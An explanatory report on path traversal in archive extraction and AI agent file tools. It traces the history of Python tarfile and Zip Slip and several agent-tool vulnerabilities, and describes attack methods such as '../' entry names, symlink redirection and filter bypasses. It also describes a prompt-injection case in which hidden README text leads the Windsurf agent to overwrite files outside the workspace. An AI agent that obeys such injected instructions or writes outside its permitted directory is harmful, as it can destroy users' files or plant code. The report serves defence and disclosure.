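# Archive Extraction and Model-Chosen File Names as Security Risks for AI Agents

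## How a file name decides where an agent writes

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to write files, run commands, fetch web pages or unpack archives. Each time it saves something, software turns a name into a location on disk. A wrong or malicious name can put the file outside the workspace, the directory the user has given the agent to work in. There it may replace a file that the user needs, or one that another program will later run. Security engineers call the use of a name that leads outside the intended directory path traversal. The flaw is much older than language models, and MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has listed it since 2006. With agents, the model itself can also choose the names, and agents often handle downloads and archives with nobody watching each step.

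### From a path to a place on disk

An operating system finds a file by its path, a string of names separated by slashes. The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes how Linux does this. A path that begins with `/`, such as `/work/notes.txt`, is absolute, and the lookup starts at the root directory, the top of the file tree. Any other path is relative, and the lookup starts at the current working directory of the process. So `notes.txt` refers to one file when the working directory is `/work` and a different file when it is `/home/ana`. The system then looks up each name in turn, in the directory it has reached so far. The file or directory named last need not exist, since the program may be about to create it.

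Every directory also has an entry `..` that stands for its parent, and the textbook attack relies only on this entry. Suppose a program unpacks an archive into `/work/job/out` (the extraction root), and the archive contains a file named `../../notes.txt`. A naive program joins the two strings into `/work/job/out/../../notes.txt`. When the system follows this path, the first `..` leads from `/work/job/out` to `/work/job` and the second leads to `/work`. The system therefore finds or creates the file at `/work/notes.txt`, two levels above the directory the user chose. A check that compares only the opening characters would let the path through, because the joined string still starts with `/work/job/out/`. The attacker doesn't need to know how deep the extraction root is, because `/..` is the same as `/` and any surplus `..` components have no effect.

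An absolute name can escape the intended directory without any `..`. MITRE's *CWE-22*, the catalogue entry on path traversal, includes the case of Python's `os.path.join`, which programmers use to put a directory in front of a file name. If the file name begins with a slash, the function discards the directory. Windows accepts the backslash as a separator as well as the slash. MITRE records a case in which a text-generation service for language models had a filter that overlooked the backslash, which let attackers delete arbitrary files on Windows machines.

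Symbolic links make the path string an even less reliable guide to where a file will be written. The Linux manual page *symlink(7)* defines a symbolic link as a special file whose contents are the pathname of another file. The target may be a directory, may be on another file system, and need not exist. Nearly every system call follows a link that appears in the directory part of a path. If `/work/job/out/data` is a symbolic link to `/srv/shared`, a write to `/work/job/out/data/notes.txt` creates `/srv/shared/notes.txt`, even though the path contains no `..`. Links also change the meaning of `..`. A program that shortens `/work/job/out/data/..` without checking the disk gets `/work/job/out`, but the system follows the link first and arrives at `/srv`.

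The usual remedy is to work out the canonical path, which is the absolute path left after the system resolves every `..` and every symbolic link. The C function described in the Linux manual's *realpath(3)* does this. A containment check, which tests whether a destination lies inside the permitted directory, should compare canonical paths rather than the original strings. But the function returns an error if the file does not exist yet, so a program about to create one has to resolve the parent directory and handle the last name separately. The check can also miss a hard link, which is a second name for the same underlying file. A hard link has no target path to resolve, so its canonical path can be inside the permitted directory even if the file's other name is outside it.

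### What an archive stores

An archive packs many files into one. Each archive entry is a stored file, directory or link, and its name can include directories, as in `docs/notes.txt`. The extracting program rebuilds the directory tree by joining each name to the extraction root. Agents also encounter archives in files that don't end in `.zip`. The Library of Congress's *ZIP File Format (PKWARE)* lists Microsoft's current Office documents, EPUB books, Java packages and Android apps among the formats that use ZIP as their container or extend it.

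TAR, the traditional Unix format, has the simpler layout. An archive is a sequence of entries, each with a header that gives its name, size and type, followed by the file's data. For a link entry, the header also gives the target. There is no table of contents, so a program has to read through the archive to find out what it contains. The order of entries matters because an early entry can create a symbolic link that a later entry's name passes through, so extracting the first changes where the later name leads.

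A ZIP archive stores much of its information twice. PKWARE's *ZIP File Format Specification* (2012) specifies a local header before each file, with the file's name, compressed and uncompressed sizes, and checksum. A central directory near the end of the archive repeats these details for every entry and adds the position of each local header, so a program can list the contents without reading the whole archive. This layout also suited floppy disks, because a program could delete or update a file by appending new data and a new central directory, leaving the old data in place.

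The two copies can differ even in a legitimate archive. A program that writes a ZIP file as a continuous stream does not know a file's compressed size when it writes the local header, so it puts zero there and records the true size after the data and again in the central directory. If the creator encrypts the central directory, the local header may hold a placeholder instead of the real name. An extractor that rejected every mismatch would therefore reject some legitimate archives. But if two programs use different copies, they can read different contents from the same file, which attackers can exploit.

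PKWARE's ZIP specification allows a file name to include a relative path but forbids a drive letter, a leading slash and backslashes. It does not exclude `..`, so `../../notes.txt` satisfies the rule. A ZIP file can also contain names that break the rule. In *Why does Windows Compressed Folders (Zip folders) reject paths*, Raymond Chen (2012) described a Microsoft customer who put a directory `A` into a ZIP file and then used a third-party tool to rename the directory to nothing. The entry `A/file.txt` became `/file.txt`, an absolute path, and Windows refused to extract it. Microsoft advised the customer not to do that. The extractor had to handle a bad name that came from a careless tool rather than an attacker.

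### One tool call, from the model's text to the disk

A language model only produces text, so it cannot access a disk directly. A program called the harness offers the model tools, runs its tool calls and returns the results. These tools commonly include a file tool, which lets the model read, write, edit or delete files by giving a path.

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a web page and save a summary. The harness sends the model this request along with a description of each tool. The model generates a call to fetch the page, and the harness fetches it and adds its text to the model's context. The model then generates a call to the file tool, which is structured text containing the tool's name, a path and the summary. The harness parses the call, joins the path to the workspace, runs whatever checks its developers wrote, and calls the operating system to open the file. The operating system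 resolves the path as described above and checks whether the permissions on the file and its directories allow the harness's account to write there. If they do, the write goes ahead, and the harness returns a text message to the model reporting success.

The workspace plays little part in this chain because it is a convention of the harness. The operating system treats it like any other directory, and an account that can write to it can usually write to the rest of the user's home directory too. If the harness's own check has a mistake, only ordinary file permissions limit where the agent can write, unless a sandbox (limits set by the operating system or a separate machine) restricts the process further.

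Sometimes the tool call doesn't include the path where a file will be written. If the model runs a command to unpack an archive, the call contains the archive's name and perhaps a destination directory. The entry names are inside the archive, and the extraction program alone determines how they are handled, so a harness could inspect every path the model supplies and still miss them.

In the example, the model read the user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight, but this training sometimes fails, and the model has no separate channel that only the user can write to. Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that leads it to follow an outsider's instructions. If those instructions concern where to save a file or what to name it, the outsider's choice ends up in the path of the tool call. The harness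 receives a well-formed request that does not show who chose the path.

### Who chooses the name

The names that an agent's software turns into paths come from an archive's author, from a remote server or from the model.

Whoever creates an archive has the most control, because they choose every entry name, link target and declared size. Anyone who can replace the archive before it reaches the agent has the same control. A server has less influence, but when a program downloads a file over the web, the server can propose a file name in the Content-Disposition response header. The server's operator or an intruder on the server can choose that name, and so can an uploader if the site reuses the name they gave. MITRE records a product for managing AI training and evaluation datasets in which an attacker could use this header to overwrite files, with either relative or absolute paths.

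The model differs from other sources of file names because it is supposed to act for the user. But a path it writes depends on everything it has read, and a developer cannot tell from the path alone which text shaped it. The location may have come from the user's request, a document, or a mistake by the model. Trusting the model's paths only until the first outside text arrives would help little, because most useful work involves outside text almost from the start. Treating every path as untrusted disrupts little legitimate work, because nearly all legitimate writes belong inside the workspace and would pass the check.

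A string can become a file path even if it doesn't look like a file name when it arrives. MITRE gives the example of a website that stores each user's profile in a file named after the user, so a user name becomes a path. In another MITRE example, a tool for managing language models took a digest, a code that identifies a file by its contents, from an untrusted server and used it without checking its format, which also allowed path traversal. In the same entry, MITRE rates path traversal as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning technology.

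MITRE's catalogue divides the territory into classes, and three of them recur in reports on agents:

- CWE-22, path traversal, covers a program that builds a path from outside input and fails to keep the result inside a restricted directory.
- CWE-59, link following, covers a program that opens a file by name without preventing that name from being a link to somewhere unintended. MITRE's *CWE-59* also mentions Zip Slip, path traversal through the names of archive entries during extraction.
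- CWE-73, external control of a file name or path, is the broadest. In MITRE's *External Control of File Name or Path* it covers any product that lets user input control or influence the paths it uses.

Read literally, the last definition would count every file tool as a weakness, because they all accept paths. The longer description in Y-Security's *CWE-73* is more useful here because it sets two conditions: an attacker can specify the path, and doing so gives the attacker a capability they would not otherwise have. Prompt injection can satisfy the first condition in any agent that reads outside material. The second depends on which locations the harness and the sandbox let a path reach. GCVE's *CWE-73*, a page in a public vulnerability database, links 1,299 recorded vulnerabilities to this class. One from September 2026 concerns NLTK, a Python library for processing language, in which an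 unsafe name for a linguistic "frame" could make the software read files outside its data directory.

### What a bad name can do

Most of the literature focuses on writes outside the workspace, which a containment check addresses. The check does not stop an agent from overwriting a file inside the workspace, because that destination is permitted. An archive may contain a `README.md` or a source file with the same name as one the user has been editing, and the extractor may replace the user's file without confirmation. The model can also overwrite a file by choosing a name already in use. In either case, the user's version is lost unless a backup exists.

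Extraction can also fill the disk, which may halt programs unrelated to the agent. Repetitive data compress extremely well, so a small archive can expand to many gigabytes, and PKWARE allows ZIP files inside ZIP files. The declared sizes offer little protection because whoever made the archive wrote them. A safer extractor counts the bytes as it writes them and stops at a limit.

Even when a file is written to the right place, its name can be misleading. A file whose name ends in `.pdf` may not contain a PDF. ZIP readers find the central directory from the end of the file, so someone can append a ZIP archive to an image and produce a file that opens as either. An agent that judges such a file by its name may pass it to the wrong program or describe it incorrectly to the user.

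The worst outcome of a misplaced write is that it runs code. Many programs read a file when they start and follow the instructions in it. The Bash shell runs the commands in the user's `.bashrc` file each time the user opens an ordinary terminal window. Other configuration files name a program to launch or a library to load. If an attacker can put text into such a file, a program that the user trusts will later carry out the attacker's commands with the user's own rights. MITRE also lists programs, libraries and the password file among the files at risk, since one extra line in the password file may create an account for the attacker. An agent that writes software faces this danger even if it stays inside the workspace, because a project directory normally contains build scripts and test settings, and the agent itself may run them a few minutes after the overwrite.

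## Unsafe archive extraction and the repair of software libraries, from 2007

For years programmers disagreed over whether the library that unpacks an archive or the person who decided to unpack it should prevent files from being written outside the extraction root. Python's developers argued about this publicly from 2007 and did not change their default until 2025. The outcome matters for agents too, because many harnesses are Python programs and models often write short Python scripts to unpack archives.

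### Python's `tarfile`, a documented danger

In August 2007 Jan Matejek reported to Python's developers, in *tarfile and directory traversal vulnerability*, that `tarfile`, the standard-library module that reads and writes TAR archives, followed `../` in entry names. An archive unpacked by an administrator could therefore replace the system's password file. GNU tar, the usual `tar` command on Linux, had once had the same flaw, but its developers had already fixed it. Matejek also described a variant that used a symbolic link and needed no `..`. The flaw is listed as CVE-2007-4559 in the CVE list, a public register of known vulnerabilities.

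Martin von Löwis, another Python developer, did not see this as a bug. He asked why it was an error to overwrite a file if the archive contained an instruction to do so and an administrator unpacked it. Matejek answered that the documentation described extraction into the current directory or one the caller chose, and that people should be able to unpack any file safely. Von Löwis was willing to add an option for this, but the default remained unsettled.

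Lars Gustäbel, who maintained the module, at first agreed with Matejek. On 28 August he filed the flaw as a security issue, *tarfile insecure pathname extraction* (Gustäbel, 2007), and attached a patch. Two days later he changed his mind. The module followed POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, and he now believed there was "no known or possible practical exploit". He reclassified the issue from security to behaviour and made only one change, commit *r57764* (2007), which added a warning to the documentation never to extract untrusted archives without inspecting them first.

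When Daniel Garcia reported an attack of this kind years later, Gustäbel (2014) called the module's behaviour "a conscious decision, not an accident". He argued that a TAR archive is a sequence of instructions for storing files, and that `tarfile` carries them out within the user's own permissions after the attacker has persuaded the user to extract the archive. He added that fixing the handling of `..` alone would achieve little, because an archive could still redirect a write through a symbolic link or a hard link, install a program that runs with the administrator's rights, write directly to a disk device, or fill the disk with compressed zeros.

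Gustäbel was right about the format, because TAR began as a way to make backups, and a backup has to restore links and permissions as they were. But the 2007 warning made every caller responsible for inspecting the archive and included no instructions for doing so, and few callers did it well. His argument also depends on a person deciding to trust the archive, which often doesn't happen when an agent unpacks it.

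### Zip Slip and the loop that programmers kept writing

The name Zip Slip comes from Snyk's *Zip Slip Vulnerability*, a disclosure published on 5 June 2018. Snyk, a software security company, had found the flaw in Java, JavaScript, Ruby, Go and .NET code, and said it affected thousands of projects. It listed projects from Oracle, Amazon, Google, Twitter and LinkedIn among them. Despite the name, the flaw also occurs with TAR, RAR, 7z and other formats that store paths.

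The faulty code was a short loop that joined the destination directory to each entry's name, opened a file at that path and copied the entry's data into it. Java had the most cases because it lacked a central library for unpacking a whole archive in one call, so programmers wrote the loop themselves or copied one from Stack Overflow. The loop works on ordinary archives, and common archiving tools don't usually let users create names with `../`, so developers' own tests were unlikely to reveal the flaw.

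Snyk began privately warning library maintainers on 15 April 2018, and the maintainer of `unzipper`, a JavaScript library, released a fix two days later. But fixing a library doesn't fix programs that have their own copy of the extraction loop. As Snyk's *Behind the disclosure* (2018) says, Zip Slip isn't a specific vulnerability in a particular package.

Attackers have used flaws of this kind against real targets. *Zip Slip, Path Traversal Vulnerability during File Decompression*, by the South Korean security company AhnLab, lists several in WinRAR, a popular Windows archiver, including one from 2025 that the RomCom hacking group reportedly exploited. AhnLab explains that an archive can place a file in the Windows Startup folder, from which Windows runs it automatically, so the victim only has to unpack the archive.

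### Trellix's count of vulnerable repositories

In 2022, researchers at Trellix, another security company, came across the `tarfile` flaw while investigating something else. Schulz (2022) recalled in *Tarfile* that they first thought it was new. They then wrote Creosote, a scanner that parses Python source code, looks for calls to `extract` and `extractall` on TAR archives, and sorts the results into three levels of confidence.

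With GitHub's help, Trellix found about 2.87 million files that used the module, in about 588,000 public repositories. TechRepublic's *350,000 open source projects at risk from Python vulnerability* reported that 61% of the repositories, or some 350,000, were vulnerable. That figure was extrapolated from a sample of 257 repositories, according to TechRadar's *This ancient unpatched Python security flaw could leave thousands of projects vulnerable*. The copy of Trellix's announcement at Vulners, a vulnerability database, shows that the company was still processing the full set when it published the estimate. Creosote also detects a code pattern that attackers cannot always exploit. For example, a script that only unpacks archives it made itself would match the pattern but be in little danger.

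Some matches were dangerous, though. Spyder, a programming environment for scientists, can save a user's variables in a TAR archive to share with colleagues. When importing such an archive, Spyder unpacked it into a temporary directory. Schulz and his colleagues made an archive with an entry that was extracted outside that directory and replaced one of Spyder's own program files. The import succeeded without an error message, and the planted code ran the next time the user opened Spyder.

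Trellix later reported that it had patched 61,895 open-source projects. Even if every maintainer had accepted the change, this would have fixed less than a fifth of the projects Trellix estimated were vulnerable, and new programs would still call the same function with the same default.

### The containment check

The usual repair for the faulty loop has four steps:

1. Join the entry's name to the extraction root, and make sure that an absolute name cannot replace the root.
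2. Normalise the result by removing every `.` and letting each `..` cancel the component before it.
3. Compare the result with the root, one component at a time. All of the root's components must appear at the start, in the same order.
4. Refuse the entry if any of them differs. Otherwise, write to the path that passed the comparison.

If the extraction root is `/work/job/out`, the name `docs/../notes.txt` becomes `/work/job/out/notes.txt`, and the check accepts it. The name `../../notes.txt` becomes `/work/notes.txt`, which the check rejects because it lacks the components `job` and `out`.

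Programmers sometimes stop after the second step. Go's `filepath.Join` joins and normalises paths in one call, and its output is easy to mistake for a safe path. A lesson from Boot.dev, a site that teaches programming, uses this function to show that a normalised path can still be outside the directory.

The comparison must work on whole path components because one directory's name can be the beginning of another's. If the root is `/work/job/out`, a plain string comparison also accepts paths in `/work/job/out-old`, because they start with the same characters. Snyk's *zip slip cheat sheet* avoids this by adding a separator to the end of the root before the comparison, so the path must start with `/work/job/out/`.

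Some extractors delete `..` components from an entry's name instead of refusing the entry. This keeps the file inside the root but can put it where neither the archive's author nor the user expected it. If an archive holds both `notes.txt` and `../notes.txt`, deletion gives them the same name and one may overwrite the other. Refusal is easier to reason about, but only if the program checks the name the extractor will use, since two ZIP readers can find different names in the same archive.

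### When one entry redirects the next

The four steps treat a path as text, but a symbolic link can change which location the path refers to. Suppose the first entry in an archive is a link called `data` that points to `/srv/shared`, and the second is a file called `data/notes.txt`. The second name has no `..` and normalises to `/work/job/out/data/notes.txt`, so it passes the check. But the extractor has already created the link, so when it writes the file, the operating system follows the link and writes to `/srv/shared/notes.txt`.

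Canonical paths solve this only if the program checks each entry immediately before writing it, when the earlier entries are already on the disk. If it checks all the names before extracting anything, `data` does not exist yet, so there is no link to resolve and the canonical path looks harmless. The program could instead predict how every link in the archive will affect every later name, but this is hard to get right.

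An extractor can also refuse links, either all of them, which suits most archives of documents or data, or only those that lead outside the root. An archive may also contain a hard link, which gives an existing file a second name. If that file is outside the root, a later entry with the same name as the hard link may overwrite it, and checking the canonical path would not detect this.

According to its manual, GNU tar normally extracts symbolic links last if their targets start with a slash or contain `..`, and it may put empty files in their places until then. In the example, `data` would be an empty file when tar reached `data/notes.txt`, and the write would fail because a file can't contain another file. Matejek demonstrated such a failure in 2007. Gustäbel did not want this method in a library because the error appears late and seems unrelated to its cause.

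Delaying the creation of the links protects only against the archive that contains them. Once tar has finished, the links are on the disk, and a second archive unpacked into the same directory can write through them. GNU's maintainers therefore recommend extracting every untrusted archive into a separate, empty directory. An agent that unpacks two downloads into one workspace goes against this advice.

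The two-archive case was later assigned CVE-2025-45582. According to OSV's *OESA-2026-1096* (2026), it affects GNU tar up to version 1.35. The developers addressed it in November 2025 with the code change *Use openat2 to jailify the extraction directory* (2025). With the Linux system call `openat2`, a program can have the operating system reject any path that leads out of a chosen directory, even through a link. The system applies this rule while opening the file, which also avoids a check-then-use race, where the path changes between the check and the write.

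### Python's new default

Petr Viktorin, an engineer at the Linux and Python distributor Red Hat, wrote the proposal that finally changed `tarfile` after a customer asked the company to fix the old flaw. In *Policies for tarfile.extractall, a.k.a. fixing CVE-2007-4559*, Viktorin (2023) conceded that Python behaved as documented but considered this irrelevant. Nobody had told users what to check, checking correctly was difficult, and a call to `extractall` looked harmless to anyone reviewing the code. Many people skipped the check or did it wrong.

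He rejected adding a second, safer class beside the old one because programmers who didn't know about the danger would keep using the unsafe default. Others in the discussion welcomed a fix in Python itself after a wave of automated pull requests to individual projects. One recalled that the maintainers of Pygments, a library that colours source code, had rejected one of these requests because the code was not security-sensitive, then received it again.

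Viktorin's plan became PEP 706 (a PEP is a formal proposal for changing Python). Viktorin (2023), *Filter for tarfile.extractall*, adds a `filter` argument to the extraction functions, which takes a function that can alter or reject each entry. The Python Steering Council accepted the design. Python calls the filter just before it extracts each entry, so the filter can take account of links that earlier entries have created. As a result, a program can't reliably preview an extraction by running all the entries through the filter in advance.

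Python includes three filters. `fully_trusted` keeps the old behaviour. `tar` keeps most Unix features but blocks the most suspicious ones. The strictest, `data`, is for archives that just carry files from one place to another. According to the current documentation, Python's *tarfile*, the `data` filter:

- strips leading slashes from names, and refuses a name that is still absolute, such as one with a Windows drive letter;
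- refuses any entry whose path would be outside the extraction root after the system follows the links;
- refuses symbolic and hard links with absolute targets or targets outside the root;
- refuses device files and pipes;
- ignores the recorded owner and group, and clears the permission bits that let a program run with another user's rights.

Changing the default at once would have broken programs that relied on it, so the developers did it in stages. Python 3.12 introduced the argument in 2023 and issued a warning when programs left it out. Python 3.14, released in October 2025, made `data` the default. *Implement PEP 706* (Viktorin, 2023) added the filter to Python 3.11 without the warning, and other older versions received it too. These versions kept the old default, so a program running on them is protected only if it specifies the filter. Ubuntu's *CVE-2007-4559* (2007) marks the flaw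 as ignored in older Python releases for this reason.

Python's developers still advise against extracting untrusted archives without inspecting them first, even with the `data` filter. The filter does not limit how much data an archive unpacks to, and it allows one entry to overwrite another. The developers recommend extracting into a new temporary directory, limiting the number and size of files, and checking for names that differ only in capitalization, which some file systems treat as the same name. If the filter stops an extraction halfway, the files already written stay on the disk until the program removes them.

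### Bypasses of the filter

On 3 June 2025, Seth Larson announced five flaws in Python's tarfile module in *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module*. Four let an archive get around the extraction filters. Depending on the flaw, the archive could write files outside the extraction root, create links that led outside it, or change the permissions or dates of files outside it. The fifth was a coding mistake that made Python, under one error setting, extract entries that a filter had refused instead of skipping them.

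The most serious flaw, CVE-2025-4517, allowed writes outside the root even under the `data` filter. Averlon's *CVE-2025-4517* attributes the flaw to an overflow in `realpath`, which resolves paths to their canonical form. When a path grew too long, `realpath` returned it only partly resolved. The filter checked this partly resolved path against the root and accepted it, but the operating system later followed the remaining links.

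Larson's announcement included a few lines of code for people who could not upgrade immediately, and he had to correct them 25 minutes later. Inspecting an archive by hand is evidently difficult even for Python's own security staff. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (2025) listed Python 3.10.18, 3.11.13, 3.12.11 and 3.13.4 as the first fixed releases in their series.

More repairs followed in 2026. Python's *Security-announce* (2026), the project's mailing list for security notices, carried four `tarfile` advisories in June, two of them about writes outside the root. In one case, a link could replace the extraction root itself and redirect everything extracted after it. The repair, Python's *tarfile.data_filter*, refuses such a link. In the other, announced by Ulbrych (2026), in *[CVE-2026-11940] tarfile extraction filter bypass allows escaping the destination directory*, Python checked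 a link at one place in the directory tree but created it at another, where the same relative target pointed outside the root. An incomplete repair in 2025 had left this flaw.

In August, Coopersmith (2026), in *[CVE-2026-19672] tarfile extraction filter bypass allows creation of directories outside the destination*, forwarded a notice of a milder flaw involving names that leave the root and come back to it. The filter resolved the whole name, found that it ended inside the root and allowed it. Python then created the intermediate directories from the original name, including some outside the root. The directories outside the root were empty, and the file itself went to the right place. Viktorin's first draft would have prevented this by refusing any name that contained `..`. The final filter allowed more names and had to handle more cases correctly.

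All of these path bypasses arose because the filter checked one path or link and the extraction code used another. Each repair has reduced the differences between the two, but Python still resolves the path first and writes the file in a separate operation. GNU tar uses `openat2` to have the operating system check the path as it opens the file.

The filter is useful despite these bypasses. Without it, an attacker can still exploit `tarfile` with just the textbook name.

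### What common extractors do by default

An agent may unpack an archive with a shell command or from a script, and extractors differ in how they handle problematic entries. The table shows how current versions normally behave, excluding bugs like those above.

| Extractor | Name with `..` | Absolute name | Links | Existing file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Info-ZIP `unzip` | Removes the `..` | Strips the leading slash | Creates symbolic links last | Asks first |
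| GNU tar | Skips the entry | Strips the leading slash | Creates risky symbolic links last | Replaces it |
| bsdtar | Refuses the entry | Strips the leading slash | Creates links, but refuses to write through symbolic ones | Overwrites it |
| Python `zipfile` | Removes the `..` | Strips the slash or drive letter | Writes a symbolic link as an ordinary file | Overwrites it |
| Python `tarfile`, 3.14 | Refuses the entry if it ends outside the root | Strips the leading slash | Refuses links that lead outside the root | Overwrites it |
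| Python `tarfile`, 3.13 and earlier | Follows it | Uses it as given | Creates them as given | Overwrites it |
| `tar` package for Node | Skips the entry | Strips the leading slash | Refuses to write through symbolic links | Replaces it |
| `unzipper` package for Node | Skips the entry if it ends outside the root | Places it under the root | Writes a symbolic link as an ordinary file | Overwrites it |

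Node is the usual system for running JavaScript outside a browser. Node programs generally extract archives with a separately installed package, so the version of that package matters as much as the version of Node. Snyk's cheat sheet lists 0.8.13 as the first safe version of `unzipper`, and a project that pinned its dependencies before April 2018 may still use an older one.

The last column is the most likely to matter to an ordinary user. Nearly all of these tools replace an existing file inside the extraction root without prompting. Only `unzip`, which agents tend to prefer for ZIP files, prompts first. If it receives no input because no one is at the terminal, it leaves the existing files alone. But its `-o` option overwrites them without a prompt, and an agent may well add that option to keep a command from waiting for input.

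Other options remove the protection against path traversal. GNU's *Absolute File Names* explains that with `-P`, tar keeps leading slashes and accepts `..`. GNU's maintainers write elsewhere in the manual that the option respects any file name in the archive. bsdtar, the `tar` command on macOS and Windows, has the same option, with the long name `--absolute-paths`. A contributor to Python's issue tracker on *tarfile* objected that this name is too narrow, because the option also turns off the checks on parent directories and symbolic links. Someone who adds it to preserve a leading slash may not realise that it disables those checks too.

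### BBOT and the installed `tar`

BBOT is an open-source Python program that gathers information about an organisation's systems on the internet. It can download archives and unpack them to inspect their contents. GitLab's *CVE-2026-12565* (2026), an advisory of 18 June 2026, reports that BBOT's `unarchive` module did not check any paths. The module ran external commands such as `tar` and relied on their protections, which differ between machines. BBOT's developers had repaired part of a related flaw in 2025, which stopped attackers from running code through Git, the version-control system, but they left the extraction unchanged. Kodem's *CVE-2026-12565* lists versions 2.3.1 to 2.8.4 as vulnerable and 2.8.5 as repaired.

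GitLab describes GNU tar before version 1.34 as unsafe, and lists Ubuntu 20.04, Debian Buster, CentOS 7 and many Docker base images as places where BBOT would find such a version. That threshold is hard to reconcile with GNU tar's history. According to GNU's release notes, tar has skipped names with `..` since version 1.30, released in December 2017, and Matejek described it in 2007 as cutting such names down to a local path. GitLab may have had links in mind, but its advisory does not explain the number. A developer who wanted to rely on tar's behaviour would have to check whether tar is safe on every system the program might run on.

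Checking the version number would not be enough either. In January 2026 Oracle, which maintains its own Linux distribution, added the `openat2` protection to its package of GNU tar 1.35 (Oracle, *ELSA-2026-0002*, 2026). The original 1.35 doesn't have it, and GNU (2026) still listed the next version as under development in July. Two machines with tar 1.35 can therefore treat the same pair of archives differently. In September Oracle's *ELSA-2026-61586-0* (2026) added further repairs, including one for an option that the January change had broken.

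A harness that lets a model run `tar` is in BBOT's position. The same command may start GNU tar on a Linux server, bsdtar on a Mac, or the much smaller BusyBox version in a minimal container, and the harness's developers may have tested only one of them. They can avoid this uncertainty by giving the model an extraction tool that uses a fixed library version, does its own containment check, and unpacks each archive into a new, empty directory.

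## File tools that accept the path a model supplies, 2025 to 2026

The model supplies a file tool's path as an argument in the tool call. Some developers of agent software passed this argument to the operating system without checking it, and others used checks that an ordinary-looking name could bypass. Path traversal therefore reappeared in code written years after Zip Slip was named. The correct containment check, which resolves the path and compares it with the workspace path one component at a time, would have prevented most of these flaws.

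Many file tools now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic for connecting language models to other software. An MCP server is a program that provides tools through this protocol. Anyone can publish one, and a user can add it to a harness with a few lines of configuration, so the harness's developers may never have seen the code that writes the files.

### Tools with no check

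LangChain is a popular library for building programs around language models. A 2023 code change, *Update File Management Tools to Include Root Directory*, let developers set a root directory for its file tools, which then refused any `..`, symbolic link or absolute path that led outside it. The root was optional, and the contributor left open whether there should be a default, noting "tradeoffs either way". Later tools often had no root directory.

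Flowise lets people build language-model applications by connecting boxes on a screen. Its WriteFileTool took a file name and some text from the model and passed both to the function that writes files. Corgea's *Flowise is vulnerable to arbitrary file write through its WriteFileTool*, a code-security company's copy of the advisory, explains that the tool never checked whether the path was inside Flowise's working directory. Anyone with an account could therefore write files anywhere on the server that Flowise could. An attacker could add a key to the list that permits remote logins, or change the command that starts Flowise.

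In the demonstration, the attacker was a registered user who built an application containing the file tools and then typed the request, so the attack did not depend on fooling the model. The application's settings gave `/`, the root of the disk, as the tools' base path, so a boundary chosen by the application's author would not have protected the server. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61913* (2025) dates the advisory to 9 October 2025. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-61913*, the tool for reading files had the same flaw, and Flowise 3.0.8 fixed both tools.

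The same omission appeared again the following summer in an MCP server described in *claude-faf-mcp Arbitrary File Read/Write via Unconfined Path Argument* (Kandhare, 2026). Many of the server's tools shared a helper function that made each path absolute but never checked whether it was inside the project directory, so every tool that called it had the flaw. Two general tools for reading and writing also had it. Version 5.7.2 fixed the flaw.

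HiddenLayer, an AI security company, described an attack on the AI code editor Windsurf in *Path Traversal in File Tools Allowing Arbitrary Filesystem Access* (2025). Its researchers put text into a README file in the user's project, partly inside a comment that the displayed page would not show. The text imitated the harness's description of the user's computer and named the whole drive as the workspace. When the agent processed the README, it read and then overwrote a file in an unrelated directory.

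The file tools apparently did not restrict paths to a workspace themselves. A sentence in the model's context specified where the workspace was, and text from an outsider could override it. To fix this, the tool has to read the workspace location from the harness's configuration, which outside text cannot change, and check every path against it.

HiddenLayer found that the attack worked even when automatic execution was off and the file-writing tool was on the user's deny list. This is a separate fault, and in some ways a worse one, because a harness should be able to refuse a forbidden tool without checking the path. The advisory covers Windsurf 1.12.12 and earlier and lists no fixed version.

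### Checks that compare the wrong thing

Anthropic's reference MCP server for files is supposed to refuse access to anything outside the directories the user lists when the server starts. *EscapeRoute*, by Beber of the security company Cymulate, describes two ways to bypass this check. Beber reported both to Anthropic on 30 March 2025.

The first flaw, CVE-2025-53110, arose because the server compared text prefixes instead of whole path components. If the permitted directory was `/work/app`, the server also accepted `/work/app-old/notes.txt`, because that path begins with the same nine characters.

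The flaw exposed only neighbouring directories whose names begin with the permitted directory's name, but these are common because people often name a backup by adding a word to the original name.

CVE-2025-53109 was more serious. The server resolved symbolic links and raised an error when the canonical path lay outside the permitted directories. However, the handler that caught this error was written for files that do not exist yet and so have no canonical path, and it checked only the parent directory.

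Suppose `/work/app/report` was a link to a system file. The server detected that the target was forbidden and raised an error. The error handler then checked `/work/app`, which was permitted, and returned the original path, so the write followed the link to the system file.

The fix should run the handler only when the operating system reports that the file is missing, and any other error should still block access. Even then, a symbolic link inside the workspace can point to a file outside it that does not exist yet. The system reports a missing file, the parent directory passes the check, and the write creates the file outside the workspace. The program must also check whether the last component of the path is a symbolic link, or open the file in a way that refuses links.

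Beber used the link flaw to write a file that macOS reads at login, which made macOS run a program of his choice. The link had to exist first, and in his demonstration a second, less privileged user of the same machine created it. An agent that unpacks archives or copies other people's projects can receive such a link without a second user. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) list 2025.7.1 as the release to install. Anthropic published that release on 1 July, three months after the report.

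During Beber's tests, the server carried out a request from Claude that used a forbidden directory. Claude then requested the server's permitted directories, found that the one it had used was not among them, and commented that this might be a security vulnerability.

Cursor, another AI code editor, also compared file names incorrectly when deciding whether to ask the user before its agent changed certain configuration files. One of these files, `.cursor/mcp.json`, lists MCP servers for Cursor to start, so anyone who can edit it can make Cursor run a program. Brett Gustafson, a researcher at the security company Lakera, found the flaw. According to Lakera, Cursor's comparison was case-sensitive, but Windows and macOS normally ignore case. If a request spelled the protected name with different capitalization, Cursor didn't ask the user, and the operating system opened the protected file. An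 extra `.` in the path had the same effect.

Cursor's developers fixed the flaw by normalising the path and comparing it without regard to case. Checking that the path stayed inside the workspace would not have helped, because the configuration file was inside it. NVD's *CVE-2025-59944 Detail* (2025), in the American government's vulnerability database, lists 1.7 as the first fixed version. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61593* records the same mistake in how Cursor's command-line agent protected its own settings file.

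Ignoring case has a small drawback on a case-sensitive disk, where the user may occasionally get an unnecessary question. The harder problem is that a list of protected names must cover every spelling the operating system accepts. Windows, for example, also gives many files a second, shortened name. A check that permits one directory and refuses the rest has fewer spellings to handle, provided it works on the canonical path.

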